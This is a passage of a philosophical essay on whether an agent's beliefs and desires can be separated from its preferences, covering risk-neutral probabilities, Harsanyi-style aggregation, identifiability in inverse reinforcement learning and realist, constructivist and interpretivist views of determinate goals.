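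Such evidence rarely supports an exact number, since two competent surgeons may read the same record differently. But a rough indication can still be useful. If Lena has studied her firm's past reorganisations and found that twice as many people were demoted as promoted, she probably thinks demotion is more likely than promotion. That would rule out the optimistic account, although c could still be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.25.

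## When does it matter which split is correct?

It matters which split is correct when we want to use an agent's beliefs or desires separately. If we only want to predict what the agent will choose from the options in the theory, any pair of beliefs and desires that fits its preferences is good enough, even after it learns something and conditionalizes. The decision theorist Robert Nau thinks economists and statisticians don't need more than this.

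### Prices that mix belief and desire

Like de Finetti, Nau starts from the prices at which someone would trade tickets that pay a dollar if a given event happens. In *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, Nau and McCardle (1991) prove a version of de Finetti's main theorem. If a person would accept any sum of the small bets she accepts individually, then either an opponent can combine some of those bets so that she loses money in every state, which economists call arbitrage, or some probability function gives each bet an expected value of at least zero.

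De Finetti took this function to be her beliefs. Nau and McCardle think it also reflects how much she would value an extra dollar in each state. If P(s) is her own probability for state s, and m(s) is the value to her of one more dollar there, the function is

π(s) = P(s) × m(s) / sum over all states t of P(t) × m(t).

Economists call these numbers risk-neutral probabilities, because someone who had them as her beliefs and valued every dollar equally would accept the same bets. They are the state-values of one extra dollar, scaled to add up to 1. The 2/3 that Savage's method gave for the downhearted Mr Smith is a risk-neutral probability.

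In Nau and McCardle's example, a share costs $20 today and will be worth $36 next year if business is good and $12 if it is bad. The interest rate is 8 percent, so $20 in the bank would grow to $21.60. The risk-neutral probability π of a good year must therefore satisfy

36π + 12 × (1 − π) = 21.60,

which gives π = 0.4. But an investor who is content with her holdings at this price may think that a good year has a probability of 0.5. She owns shares, so she will be richer in a good year, and an extra dollar will then be worth only two thirds as much to her as in a bad one. Her probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, multiplied by 2 and 3, are in the ratio 0.4 to 0.6.

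In the utility function Nau and McCardle use for her, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to e^(−w/200), where w is her wealth. Each share makes her $24 richer in a good year than in a bad one, so if she has no other risks, she reaches the ratio of two thirds with about 3.4 shares. An investor with the same utility function who gives a good year a probability of 0.6 buys about 6.8 shares. Both then have a risk-neutral probability of 0.4 for a good year, although they still disagree about how likely one is. If people can trade freely in bets on every state, their risk-neutral probabilities become the same, because anyone whose risk-neutral probabilities differ from the market's has a reason to keep trading.

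Some decisions require only the mixture. Suppose a firm can buy a licence to wait a year before deciding whether to build a plant. The plant would then cost $112.32 and bring in $180 in a good year or $60 in a bad one, so the firm would build only in a good year, for a profit of $67.68. The licence is worth 0.4 × 67.68/1.08 = $25.07 today, whatever the managers believe, because they could get the same payoffs by borrowing $31.33 and adding $25.07 of their own money to buy 2.82 shares. If they used their own probability of 0.5 and discounted by the 20 percent return they expect on the share, they would value the licence at $28.20 and might pay too much for it.

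Nau (1995), in *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities*, applies the idea to decisions in general. Suppose Mr Smith must decide whether to accept a job in another town. The move would lower his utility by 20 units if his wife survives and raise it by 30 if she dies. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so the job is worth 1/2 × (−20) + 1/2 × 30 = 5, and he should accept. Asked to value the move in dollars, he says −$20 if she survives and $60 if she dies, because a dollar would be worth only half as much to him if she died. With the probabilities we infer from his bets, the job is worth 2/3 × (−20) + 1/3 × 60, or about $6.67. This is also positive, so we reach the right decision with the wrong probabilities. The value of a dollar in a state changes the probability we infer for that state and his dollar valuation there by the same factor in opposite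 directions, so the two errors cancel.

For this reason, Nau concludes in *Research Summary* that the problem "presents no difficulty, in principle, for either statistical decision theory or economics". He applies the same idea to game theorists' common assumption that all players start from the same beliefs. He suggests that after the players have bet with one another, they share a set of risk-neutral probabilities, but their beliefs may still differ. *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (Nau 2025) still holds that behaviour doesn't reveal pure belief and that this needn't be a problem.

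I think he is right about the licence and the job, but in both cases we use the inferred probabilities only with their matching dollar values. The errors no longer cancel if we combine Mr Smith's 2/3 with someone else's utilities.

### Asking an expert

Baccelli imagines that you need to predict an election in a distant country and consult a local expert. The expert believes that one candidate will win, but she hates him, and if he won, she would be too unhappy to care about money. If you inferred her beliefs from her bets, you would therefore conclude that she thought he had no chance.

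A milder dislike can also mislead you. Suppose she thinks he has a 0.8 probability of winning, and a dollar would be worth a tenth as much to her if he won as if he lost. Her risk-neutral probability of his winning is 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1), or about 0.29. Suppose also that a dollar is worth the same to you whoever wins, and you can pay $40 for insurance that pays $100 if he wins. You would value the insurance at $80 and buy it if you used her real probability, but you would value it at about $29 and turn it down if you used the one her bets suggest. You can't avoid this mistake by using her state-values, because they include her feelings about the candidate, and you want to combine her opinion with your own interests.

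Baccelli points out that insurers face this problem with rare disasters such as epidemics and terrorist attacks. They have few past cases, so they rely on experts. An earthquake expert who lives near a fault might need money far more after an earthquake, and her bets would then exaggerate the danger. Nau and McCardle report a similar warning from Kadane and Winkler that we often want someone's opinion about exactly the events in which she has a stake.

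The split also matters when inferring probabilities from market prices. Someone who read the share price above as a forecast would put the probability of a good year at 0.4, even if every investor put it at 0.5 or more.

### Replacing someone's beliefs

Sometimes we want to act on a person's desires but use better information than she has. Suppose a client asks an adviser to choose investments for her. He knows more than she does about which of two states will occur, so he wants to combine her utilities with his own probabilities. But two different pairs of probabilities and utilities fit all her past choices.

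| | Probability of state 1 | Probability of state 2 | Utility of x dollars in state 1 | Utility of x dollars in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | x | x |
| Representation 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3x/2 | 3x/4 |

On both accounts, x dollars have a state-value of x/2 in each state. The adviser thinks state 1 has a probability of 0.8 and state 2 has a probability of 0.2. He must choose between an investment that pays $10 in state 1 and one that pays $50 in state 2.

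With representation 1's utilities, the first investment is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the second 0.2 × 50 = 10, so he should choose the second. With representation 2's utilities, the first is worth 0.8 × 15 = 12 and the second 0.2 × 37.5 = 7.5, so he should choose the first. He can't determine from her past choices which representation's utilities are correct.

If the client had only learned new evidence, the two accounts would still have agreed, as the two accounts of Mr Smith did after his wife's test result. A report four times as likely in state 1 as in state 2 would raise her probability of state 1 to 0.8 in representation 1, but only to 2/3 in representation 2. To reach 0.8 in representation 2, she would need a report eight times as likely in state 1 as in state 2.

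The adviser doesn't need to know the client's prior if he only applies his evidence to her state-values, because this leaves her prior in place. But if he thinks her prior was unreasonable and wants to replace it, he has to know what it was.

The same thing happens with any two pairs of this kind. Suppose (P, u) fits someone's choices, and so does a reweighted pair with probabilities Q and utilities P(s) × u(x)/Q(s). If we give both pairs the new probabilities R, an act f has an expected utility of

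sum over all states s of R(s) × u(f(s))

with the first pair, and

sum over all states s of R(s) × [P(s)/Q(s)] × u(f(s))

with the second. If P and Q differ, the factor in square brackets is larger in some states than in others, so the two pairs trade off gains in those states at different rates. As long as R is positive there and outcomes can vary finely, as amounts of money can, we can find two acts that they rank differently.

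### Combining several people's preferences

A government that wants to respect its citizens' preferences may also have to separate their desires from their beliefs. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a utility function for society is the sum of utility functions for the individuals if two conditions hold. First, each person's preferences and the social preferences must satisfy expected utility theory. Second, the social preferences must be Paretian, which means that society is indifferent between two options if everyone is, and prefers one if at least one person prefers it and no one prefers the other. Harsanyi assumed that everyone knew the objective probabilities. Later versions based on Savage's theory don't assume that people agree on probabilities, but Broome explains that the conditions can't all hold unless everyone's probabilities, including society's, are the same.

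Suppose Tom thinks the chance of rain is 0.2, and the town council thinks it is 0.5. The council can give Tom a bet that pays him $100 if it stays dry or one that pays him $200 if it rains. Suppose also that, for both Tom and the council, each additional dollar he gets is worth as much as the last. Tom prefers the first bet, because its expected value is $80 by his probabilities and the second's is $40. If no one else cares which bet he gets, a Paretian council must prefer the first too. But by the council's own probabilities, the first is worth $50 and the second $100. To be Paretian, the council must share Tom's probabilities, and by the same argument it must share everyone else's.

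If Vera thinks there is a 0.8 chance of rain, the council could still satisfy both her and Tom by adding their state-values. It would then bet for each of them according to that person's own beliefs. But this violates P3, because the council would prefer a dollar for Vera to two dollars for Tom if it rained, and the reverse if it stayed dry.

The council could instead use people's desires but its own probabilities. In this "ex post" approach, which Broome had defended in earlier work, the council must agree with unanimous preferences about final outcomes, but not about uncertain prospects. It replaces everyone's beliefs at once, so it needs the correct split for each person. The approach also assumes that preferences about final outcomes don't depend on beliefs, which Broome questioned with his example of the swimmer. He finds this objection strong but not conclusive, because complete possible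 worlds might serve as final outcomes. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, no proposition describes a complete world, so the ex post approach isn't available. That is one reason he wanted to know whether Harsanyi's theorem holds there.

One part of it holds quite generally. Set the desirability of T, the proposition that is always true, at 0 for everyone. Suppose that the individual and social preferences satisfy Bolker's axioms, that the social preferences are Paretian, and that for each person some proposition matters to her but is as good as T for everyone else. Broome proves that V, the product of probability and desirability, then adds up across people:

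V_society(A) = sum over all persons i of e_i × V_i(A), with every e_i > 0.

Dividing by society's probability for A gives

U_society(A) = sum over all persons i of e_i × [P_i(A)/P_society(A)] × U_i(A).

If everyone has the same probabilities, the ratio in square brackets is 1, and society's desirability is a weighted sum of the individuals' desirabilities. If their probabilities differ, a person's weight can change from one proposition to the next. People's probabilities needn't agree in the representations we start with, as long as permitted transformations can make them agree. Broome says this condition is both necessary and sufficient. His assumptions so far guarantee agreement only about propositions that everyone finds exactly as good as T.

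He gives an example in which this isn't enough. I have turned its four regions into four plans the council might choose. Vera and Tom each care only about which plan the council chooses, and they think all four are equally likely.

| | Vera's desirability | Tom's desirability | Their probability | Council's probability | Council's desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 |
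| Plan 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Plan 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Plan 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 |

If a proposition has desirability x for Vera and y for Tom, its desirability for the council is 2(x + y)/(4 + x − y). This increases with both x and y, so the council's preferences are Paretian. But "plan 3 or 4" is worth 1 to Vera, 0 to Tom and 0.4 to the council, while "plan 2 or 3" is worth 0 to Vera, 1 to Tom and 0.67 to the council.

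No permitted transformation removes the disagreement about probabilities. The council finds plans 2 and 4 exactly as good as T, so their probabilities stay at 0.125 and 0.375. To match them, we must set c, the one free number in the transformation, to 0.5 for Vera and −0.5 for Tom. But plan 1 then has a probability of 0.125 for Vera and 0.375 for Tom. The council's preferences are therefore coherent and Paretian without being a sum of Vera's and Tom's. (It could have added up their desirabilities if it had used their probabilities, but nothing in the conditions forced it to.)

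To rule out such cases, Broome adds two assumptions. One is that everyone's desirabilities are unlimited in both directions, so c must be 0 and no one's probabilities can change. The other is that for anything that could happen to one person, however good or bad, some proposition is as good or bad for her and as good as T for everyone else. We need such propositions for the same reason we needed bets that mattered only to Tom. In a second example, Broome describes two people with unlimited desirabilities but different probabilities. Their interests are so similar that nothing very good or very bad for one is neutral for the other. Paretian social preferences exist for them, but none are a sum of the two people's own preferences.

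Broome finds the assumption about independent interests implausible, because nearly everyone ranks nuclear war close to the bottom and it is hard to think of anything that would be just as bad for one person while everyone else regarded it calmly. The extra transformations in Jeffrey's theory made it harder to find utilities that add up, though he had expected them to make it easier. He suspects that Harsanyi's theorem works in other theories partly because those theories require preferences over causally impossible gambles, which fix the probabilities and utilities more tightly. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) proves a much more general version of Harsanyi's theorem, but it still assumes a strong form of Independence, which Jeffrey's theory does not assume.

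### Learning what a demonstrator wants

Researchers in artificial intelligence face the same problem when they want a machine to learn someone's goals by watching her. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes what a demonstrator does in each situation and looks for a reward function, a score for each action in each situation, that would explain her behaviour. If the machine then pursues that reward using its own knowledge of the world, it keeps her desires but replaces her beliefs.

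Suppose a courier always takes a ferry, which is worth 6 to her, instead of a bridge that may be closed. She may think the bridge has an even chance of being open, and value crossing it at 10 and finding it closed at 0. Or she may be sure it is open but value crossing it at 5, because she is afraid of heights. Either way, the expected value of choosing the bridge is 5. If a route planner has data showing that the bridge is open, it should send her across in the first case but not in the second.

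Even if we know the demonstrator's beliefs, her behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function. As *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, a constant reward makes every possible behaviour optimal, so it always fits. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the remaining freedom more exactly. We can assign any long-term value we like to each state, and some reward function will then fit. For example, suppose the demonstrator chooses better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their value. Write v(s) for the long-term value of being in state s, and γ for the factor by which she discounts the next step. Then for any choice of v, her behaviour fits the reward

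r(s, a) = log(probability that she chooses a in s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state after a).

The last term depends on what she thinks the action will lead to. If we attribute different beliefs to her, we can adjust the reward to compensate exactly and still predict the same behaviour. So if we don't know her beliefs, we have a second free choice besides v, which works much like reweighting in Savage's theory.

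Watching the demonstrator in several environments can help identify her reward function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers an experimenter who can, for example, rearrange a maze and watch her in each layout. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* includes a case with quadratic rewards in which two agents share a reward function but discount the future at different rates. Their combined behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward will carry over to new environments, even if we haven't fully identified it, if the environments' transition probabilities are linearly independent. This condition resembles Baccelli's for agents who can influence events. But these methods work only if we know the probabilities on which the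 demonstrator acts. If she may be wrong about where the new corridors lead, each new maze adds another unknown belief.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) poses the harder problem of estimating an agent's reward, its beliefs about the effects of its actions, and the actual effects all at once. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), no work in this field had tried to infer an agent's beliefs and goals together from its behaviour alone.

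*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions studies that get information about people's beliefs by having them perform tasks with known rewards. We can assume that a driver doesn't want to hit obstacles, for example, so if she steers into them, we learn something about her skill or her beliefs. This is like dividing Mr Smith's state-values by known utilities. We can use the result in a new task only if her beliefs carry over to it.

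*MA-UITD* (2026), a method for several interacting agents, first estimates the agents' beliefs from their behaviour and then infers their rewards given those beliefs. It leaves estimating them jointly to future work. The observed behaviour also provides little evidence about rewards in states that the agents never visited, which a machine with different beliefs may well reach.

Unknown beliefs can also distort people's judgements of a machine's behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies evaluators whose feedback depends on what they believe the machine did. Even with a model of those beliefs, several ways of scoring the behaviour may fit the same feedback. The paper calls this remaining freedom the ambiguity and proves that it doesn't depend on the evaluator's true scores, so we can calculate it from the model before collecting any feedback.

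A separate problem arises if the demonstrator may be irrational. The courier might know that the bridge is open, want to cross it, and still take the ferry out of habit. We would then have to find out how her desires produce her behaviour, and knowing her beliefs wouldn't tell us. The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that inferring rewards is impossible if we assume nothing about how rational the demonstrator is. Assuming that the courier is rational would rule out habit, but it wouldn't tell us whether she doubts that the bridge is open or is afraid of heights, since taking the ferry is rational in both cases.

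## Does the non-uniqueness mean that an agent has no determinate goal?

It does if an agent's preferences are the only thing that could settle what its goal is. The argument for this has four steps:

1. An agent's goal is its utility function.
2. Only facts about an agent's preferences could settle which utility function it has.
3. Those preferences fit several utility functions that differ by more than unit and zero.
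4. So nothing settles which of these functions is the agent's goal.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks that agents have determinate goals must reject one of the first three steps.

It has been proved that an agent's preferences can fit several utility functions, but there are exceptions. In Jeffrey's theory, only one function fits, apart from the choice of unit and zero, if the agent's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. The same is true of an agent who, like the archer, has enough influence on events. But it would be odd to rest determinate goals on these exceptions, because the archer would then have a determinate goal and Mr Smith would have none, merely because Mr Smith can't affect his wife's operation. In Jeffrey's theory, the rival functions may also differ very little if the agent's best and worst prospects are extreme enough. We could then conclude only that the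 agent's goal is slightly indeterminate.

In Jeffrey's theory, equating an agent's goal with her utility function is doubtful even before any transformation. Broome's swimmer gave a swim a desirability of 8 because she expected cramp one time in ten. If she came to expect it half the time, the desirability would fall to 0, although she would like swimming and dislike cramp as much as before. A proposition's desirability measures what someone wants independently of what she expects only if all the more specific ways it could be true are equally good, as with Lena's promotion.

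Most of the philosophical dispute is about the second step, that nothing except preference could settle an agent's utilities.

### Belief and desire as causes of preference

Elliott describes two sides, constructivists and realists, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. Constructivists think that preferences are fundamental and that a probability function only describes a pattern in them. Realists think that degrees of belief are psychological states in their own right, which help cause preferences. If realists are right, and the same holds for desire, then preferences are evidence of what an agent wants but don't determine it.

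Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that a representation theorem can't show what anyone believes or wants. We can represent a bank machine as a tireless teller, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximizes expected utility, suffers a blow to the head that gives him all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are unchanged, the theorem would give him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

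One could object that such a man is impossible, because nobody counts as wanting something if he is never disposed to bring it about. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this adds a premise to the theorem, and they ask what supports it. The premise is implausible as a claim about actual people. Beliefs affect fear and anger as well as preference, and emotions can stop a belief from affecting what someone does. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. If the premise is instead a definition, so that "utility" simply means whatever the theorem supplies, then everyone who has utilities automatically maximizes expected utility, and advising anyone to do so is pointless.

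Ideal agents have no such lapses, so evidence about cockroaches doesn't count against a premise restricted to them. The restricted premise is that if someone's preferences satisfied all the axioms, the theorem's pair would describe her real beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg find this incredible too, since nobody has ever met such a person. They point out that she might have state-dependent utilities, like the downhearted Mr Smith, in which case the pair from Savage's theorem would misdescribe her.

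This is a good case against settling goals by preference alone, but it doesn't establish that every agent has a determinate goal. The Holmes story stipulates that he has Moriarty's desires. Someone who doubts that there are desires behind preferences will doubt the story too, and Meacham and Weisberg themselves say we can't be sure that degrees of belief and utilities are viable notions until serious work has been done in psychology. Decision theorists also specify an ideal agent only by its preferences. Two agents can meet that specification and still want different things, as Mr Smith and the man who wouldn't miss her do, so for a realist the non-uniqueness shows that the specification is incomplete.

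### Belief on a scale from 1 to 10

The philosopher Lyle Zynda is the usual representative of the opposite view. His argument in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* starts from a different kind of non-uniqueness, like that of the umbrella-carrier's squared probabilities, which no longer add up to 1. In his example, we replace every probability p with

b = 9p + 1,

so that belief runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain.

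The walker who gave rain a probability of 0.6 now believes in rain to degree 6.4 and in dry weather to degree 4.6. These add up to 11, although "rain or no rain" gets 10. If we kept the ordinary rule of multiplying and adding, we would get two answers for the same act. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, so it would be worth 10 × 5 = 50 if we treated the weather as one event, and 6.4 × 5 + 4.6 × 5 = 55 if we treated it as two. The decision rule therefore has to change along with the beliefs:

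value of an act = sum over events E of [b(E) × u(outcome in E) − u(outcome in E)].

Subtracting the utility once for each event removes the extra 1, so every act gets 9 times its old expected utility. Taking the umbrella is worth 5.4 × 5 + 3.6 × 5 = 45, and leaving it is worth 5.4 × 0 + 3.6 × 10 = 36, so she still takes it.

The new scale doesn't have to be a linear function of the old one. Elliott replaces p with 10 to the power p and multiplies where the ordinary rule adds. Rain gets 3.98 and dry weather 2.51. The value of an act is the product of these numbers, each raised to the power of the act's utility in that event. Taking the umbrella is worth 3.98⁵ × 2.51⁵, or 100,000, and leaving it is worth 3.98⁰ × 2.51¹⁰, or 10,000. These values are 10 to the power of the old expected utilities, 5 and 4.

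Reweighting changes different things, as we can see by putting the walker's three descriptions side by side.

| | Rain | No rain | Utility of "dry but encumbered" | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5 | multiply and add |
| Zynda's | 6.4 | 4.6 | 5 | subtract 1 from each belief, then multiply and add |
| Reweighted | 0.2 | 0.8 | 15 in rain, 2.5 in dry weather | multiply and add |

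Zynda's version keeps the utilities the same and still treats rain as more likely than dry weather. The walker wants the same things as in the original version, so Zynda's example by itself doesn't show that the walker lacks a determinate goal. Reweighting keeps the laws of probability and the ordinary rule, but it makes rain the less likely state and changes how much the walker cares about it. The reweighted pair therefore does support the argument against a determinate goal.

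Elliott thinks a realist should treat Zynda's version and reweighting differently, and offers a test for when two descriptions are equivalent. First, there must be a fixed translation between the numbers of the two theories, whichever event or outcome a number belongs to. Second, beliefs and desires must remain separate factors, so that any admissible beliefs can go with any admissible desires in either theory. Third, matching descriptions must yield the same preferences. Zynda's version passes, since 0.6 always becomes 6.4 and every utility stays the same. It is like a ruler that shows 10 to the power of the length in metres. Rods of 1 and 2 metres measure 10 and 100 on this ruler, and 1,000 when laid end to end, so we multiply the readings instead of adding them, but the rods are the same. Reweighting fails because a utility of 5 would have to become both 15 and 2.5.

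Other cases depend on what a number stands for. In the earlier example, the probabilities are squared and the decision rule takes their square root, which undoes the change. If the square root represents an attitude to risk, this describes a different person, whose odd beliefs and odd attitude happen to cancel out. If squaring and then taking the root is only a roundabout way of writing 0.6, it describes the same person.

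Elliott doesn't discuss Jeffrey's theory, but a similar comparison suggests that the pessimistic and optimistic accounts of Lena describe different people too. Promotion and keeping her post both have a probability of 0.25 on the first account. On the second, promotion has 0.45 and keeping her post still has 0.25. No fixed translation of probabilities could do that. (The test would need some adjustment, because desirability and probability aren't independent factors in Jeffrey's theory.)

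Zynda himself concluded more broadly that the only real features of someone's beliefs are those common to every function that could combine with some measure of value to yield her preferences. He argued that these functions all rank events in the same order, from less to more likely. He combined this with Patrick Maher's view that attributions of probability and utility are "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". On this combined view, the choice between p and 9p + 1 is a matter of convention.

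Meacham and Weisberg object that a bare order leaves out too much. You would readily stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush's being an alien, but you might hesitate between Bush's being an alien and Dick Cheney's being one. The obvious explanation is that the gap in confidence is huge in the first case and tiny in the second, but an order doesn't record the size of gaps. Elliott adds that looking for common features is a mistake. The ordinary ruler and the one that multiplies don't share addition, yet it is still a fact about the rods that their lengths in metres add up. Zynda may also have meant something richer than a bare order, though most later writers have taken him to mean only that.

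A constructivist can extend the idea to the reweighted pairs, but then even the order is no longer determinate, since the walker finds rain likelier than not on one account and unlikely on the other. The best argument for this position is that the rival pairs imply the same choices, even after the agent learns something new, so a further fact about which pair was correct would make no difference to anything the agent did. But when the two pairs that fit a client's past choices would lead her adviser to recommend different investments, the constructivist must say that neither recommendation serves her wishes better, which is harder for the client to accept than for someone like Nau.

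### The best overall interpretation

Interpretivists seek a middle position. They think an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of it, and that making sense of an agent involves more than matching its preferences.

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his movements, his history and the states of every part of his body, but nothing else about him. Lewis asks how far these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He assumes that two men who were alike in all these ways couldn't differ in their desires, so Karl's desires are indeterminate wherever the physical facts don't settle them.

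Lewis proposes six principles that an interpretation should satisfy, more or less. One of them, Rationalization, requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does, which Lewis would spell out as maximizing expected utility. All the rival pairs satisfy it. The Principle of Charity is more selective. It says that we should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire, by our lights, while allowing for his evidence and training. In Lewis's refined version, a single method of learning from evidence should lead roughly to our beliefs from our evidence and to Karl's beliefs from his. Similarly, a single set of basic values should lead roughly to our desires from our beliefs and to Karl's from his. Another principle, Manifestation, says that Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has some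 special reason for deception or secrecy. (Lewis also asks for simplicity, but in the rules that give Karl's sentences their meanings.)

We can use the principle of charity to choose between belief–desire pairs that fit the same preferences. The optimistic Lena believed that her manager's coin would favour heads if her promotion depended on it, and nobody with ordinary evidence about coins ought to believe that. If we insist on a probability of 1/2, c must be 0, and the pessimistic account is the right one.

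But charity applies to desires as well as beliefs, and being charitable about one can conflict with being charitable about the other. Suppose the walker has seen a forecast that makes 0.2 a sensible probability for rain. If we assign her that probability, we have to say that she values getting through a wet day with an umbrella six times as much as getting through a dry day with one. If we instead assign her the same utility on both days, we have to say that she ignores the forecast and expects rain. Lewis's principle doesn't settle whether reasonable beliefs matter more than ordinary desires, which is a serious gap if we are interested in agents whose values may be unlike ours.

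In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise a related worry about whose evidence and desires a charitable interpretation should rely on. Three charitable interpreters with different evidence and different desires would interpret the same person in three ways. Lewis saw that charity relies on the interpreter's opinions, and asked whether it would be better to rely on an opinion we don't hold. That may be fair advice for an interpreter, but it doesn't explain how Karl could have one determinate goal if equally reasonable interpreters would attribute different goals to him.

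Donald Davidson, the other main defender of this approach, looked for an interpretation that makes a person consistent, mostly right about the world and attracted to what is good. According to the abstract of *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* (2004), he held that the normative character of thought and action puts a structure on the attitudes we can correctly attribute to others. He avoided Ramsey's method because its gambles are described in sentences, so an interpreter would have to understand the person's language before starting. Jeffrey's theory seemed more suitable, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report that both Davidson and Lewis were struck by the power of Bolker's theorem.

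Bolker's theorem doesn't give a unique answer, because it leaves the parameter c free. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that if an interpretivist relies on existing theorems, the method either underdetermines the interpretation, doesn't apply to ordinary agents, or needs information that the interpreter can't have. The remedies for Jeffrey's theory seem to fit this pattern. One requires unlimited desirabilities, which few ordinary people have, and another uses judgements of likelihood, which are among the mental facts that the interpreter was supposed to work out. Preferences also need interpreting before any theorem applies, because even a preference for tea over coffee is a mental state with a content.

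Lewis could reply that he never relied on the theorem alone. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) says that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were a unique being. The evidence could also include how others of Karl's kind form their beliefs and desires. This would help with Mr Smith, who resembles many other husbands, but not with an ideal agent that had no others of its kind.

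Interpretivists therefore reject the claim that only preferences matter, but they don't promise a unique answer. Philosophers in the tradition that began with W. V. Quine expect some indeterminacy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes indeterminacy as the claim that there can never be a uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

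### Probability as a measure of caring

We could also accept that probability and utility can't be separated and conclude that both belong to the goal. Demski thinks his picture of rotating arrows makes it somewhat more natural to see probabilities as a measure of how much an agent cares about what happens in each possible world. On the more usual view, they are estimates of which world is real. If probabilities measure caring, the walker's 0.6 means that three fifths of her concern goes to worlds where it rains. Reweighting is then harmless, because it only moves a factor from "how much she cares about this world" to "how much she cares about this outcome in this world" without changing their product, which is what matters to her.

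The objection that evidence changes probabilities, whereas a weather forecast is no reason to care more about rain, is less damaging than it looks. Suppose the walker's concern is divided as follows before she hears the forecast.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Forecast of dry weather | 0.12 | 0.32 |

If the forecast is for rain, she can ignore the worlds in the bottom row. The remaining weights are 0.48 and 0.08, or six to one. She still cares about the remaining worlds in the same proportions as before, because conditionalization never changes those proportions. On the caring view, then, she learns from evidence which worlds she can still affect, and only her prior represents how much she cares about each one.

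The view is harder to accept when people disagree. Tom gave rain a probability of 0.2 and Vera gave it 0.8. If they have the same evidence and their probabilities measure concern, they don't disagree about the weather, and neither can be wrong. The adviser also couldn't replace his client's unreasonable prior with a better one, because her prior would be part of what she wanted.

In the discussion of Demski's post, one reader replied that the rotation doesn't show that probability and utility are inextricable. He preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who based probability on conditions for coherent belief. This approach introduces probability as a part of reasoning, before considering what anyone wants. Another reader asked why we should call one factor "probability" if we started with only a preference relation.

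The first reply seems right about what probability is for. Someone who wanted nothing could still reason about whether it will rain. But the reply doesn't determine which probabilities a given agent has, because 0.6 and 0.2 are both coherent. To decide between them, we would need to know how the agent reasons. The second reader's question is also a problem for the caring view, because algebra alone gives no more reason to call the factor "caring" than "belief".

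### What all the pairs have in common

Perhaps we should identify the agent's goal with whatever all the fitting pairs share, instead of looking for the one correct utility function. How much they share depends on the theory.

| Theory | What all the pairs share | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| von Neumann and Morgenstern | the ranking of outcomes and the ratios between differences in utility | only the unit and zero |
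| Savage, if utility may vary with the state | the same, within each non-null state, and the trade-offs between states | how much an outcome is worth in one state compared with another |
| Jeffrey | the ranking of propositions, the probabilities of those exactly as good as T, and one number for any four unequally good propositions | whether a possible gain is larger than a possible loss |

The number for four propositions needs some explanation. Suppose their desirabilities are w, x, y and z. The number is

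[(w − y) / (x − y)] ÷ [(w − z) / (x − z)],

which mathematicians call a cross-ratio. When we apply a fractional linear transformation, each difference changes by a common factor and by one factor for each of its two propositions. Every proposition occurs once above the line and once below it, so all these factors cancel.

For Lena, let the four be promotion, "promoted or keeps her post", keeping her post, and demotion. The pessimistic account gives them desirabilities of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Measured from her present post, promotion is twice as large a gain as "promoted or keeps her post", and measured from demotion it is 1.5 times as large. On the optimistic account, the corresponding figures are about 1.56 and 1.17. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 4/3 on both accounts. No permitted transformation of Lena's desirabilities can change this ratio, but it would be strange to offer it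 as a description of what she wants.

Together, the shared features amount to her preference ranking, because the ranking determines which pairs fit. So the proposal is that an agent's goal is its preference relation. This has some appeal, because the ranking is determinate and guides every choice the agent makes, even after conditionalizing on new evidence. Looking back on his post, Demski came to think that an agent can have expected values for everything without having a utility function that they are expectations of. In Jeffrey's theory, such an agent would have everything it needs to act.

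But we usually expect a goal to be independent of belief, and a preference ranking isn't. Two walkers may both want only to stay dry and unencumbered, to the same degree, and rank taking an umbrella differently because they started with different opinions about the weather. If a goal were a preference ranking, they would have different goals. The downhearted Mr Smith would have the same goal as a man who would enjoy money just as much without his wife.

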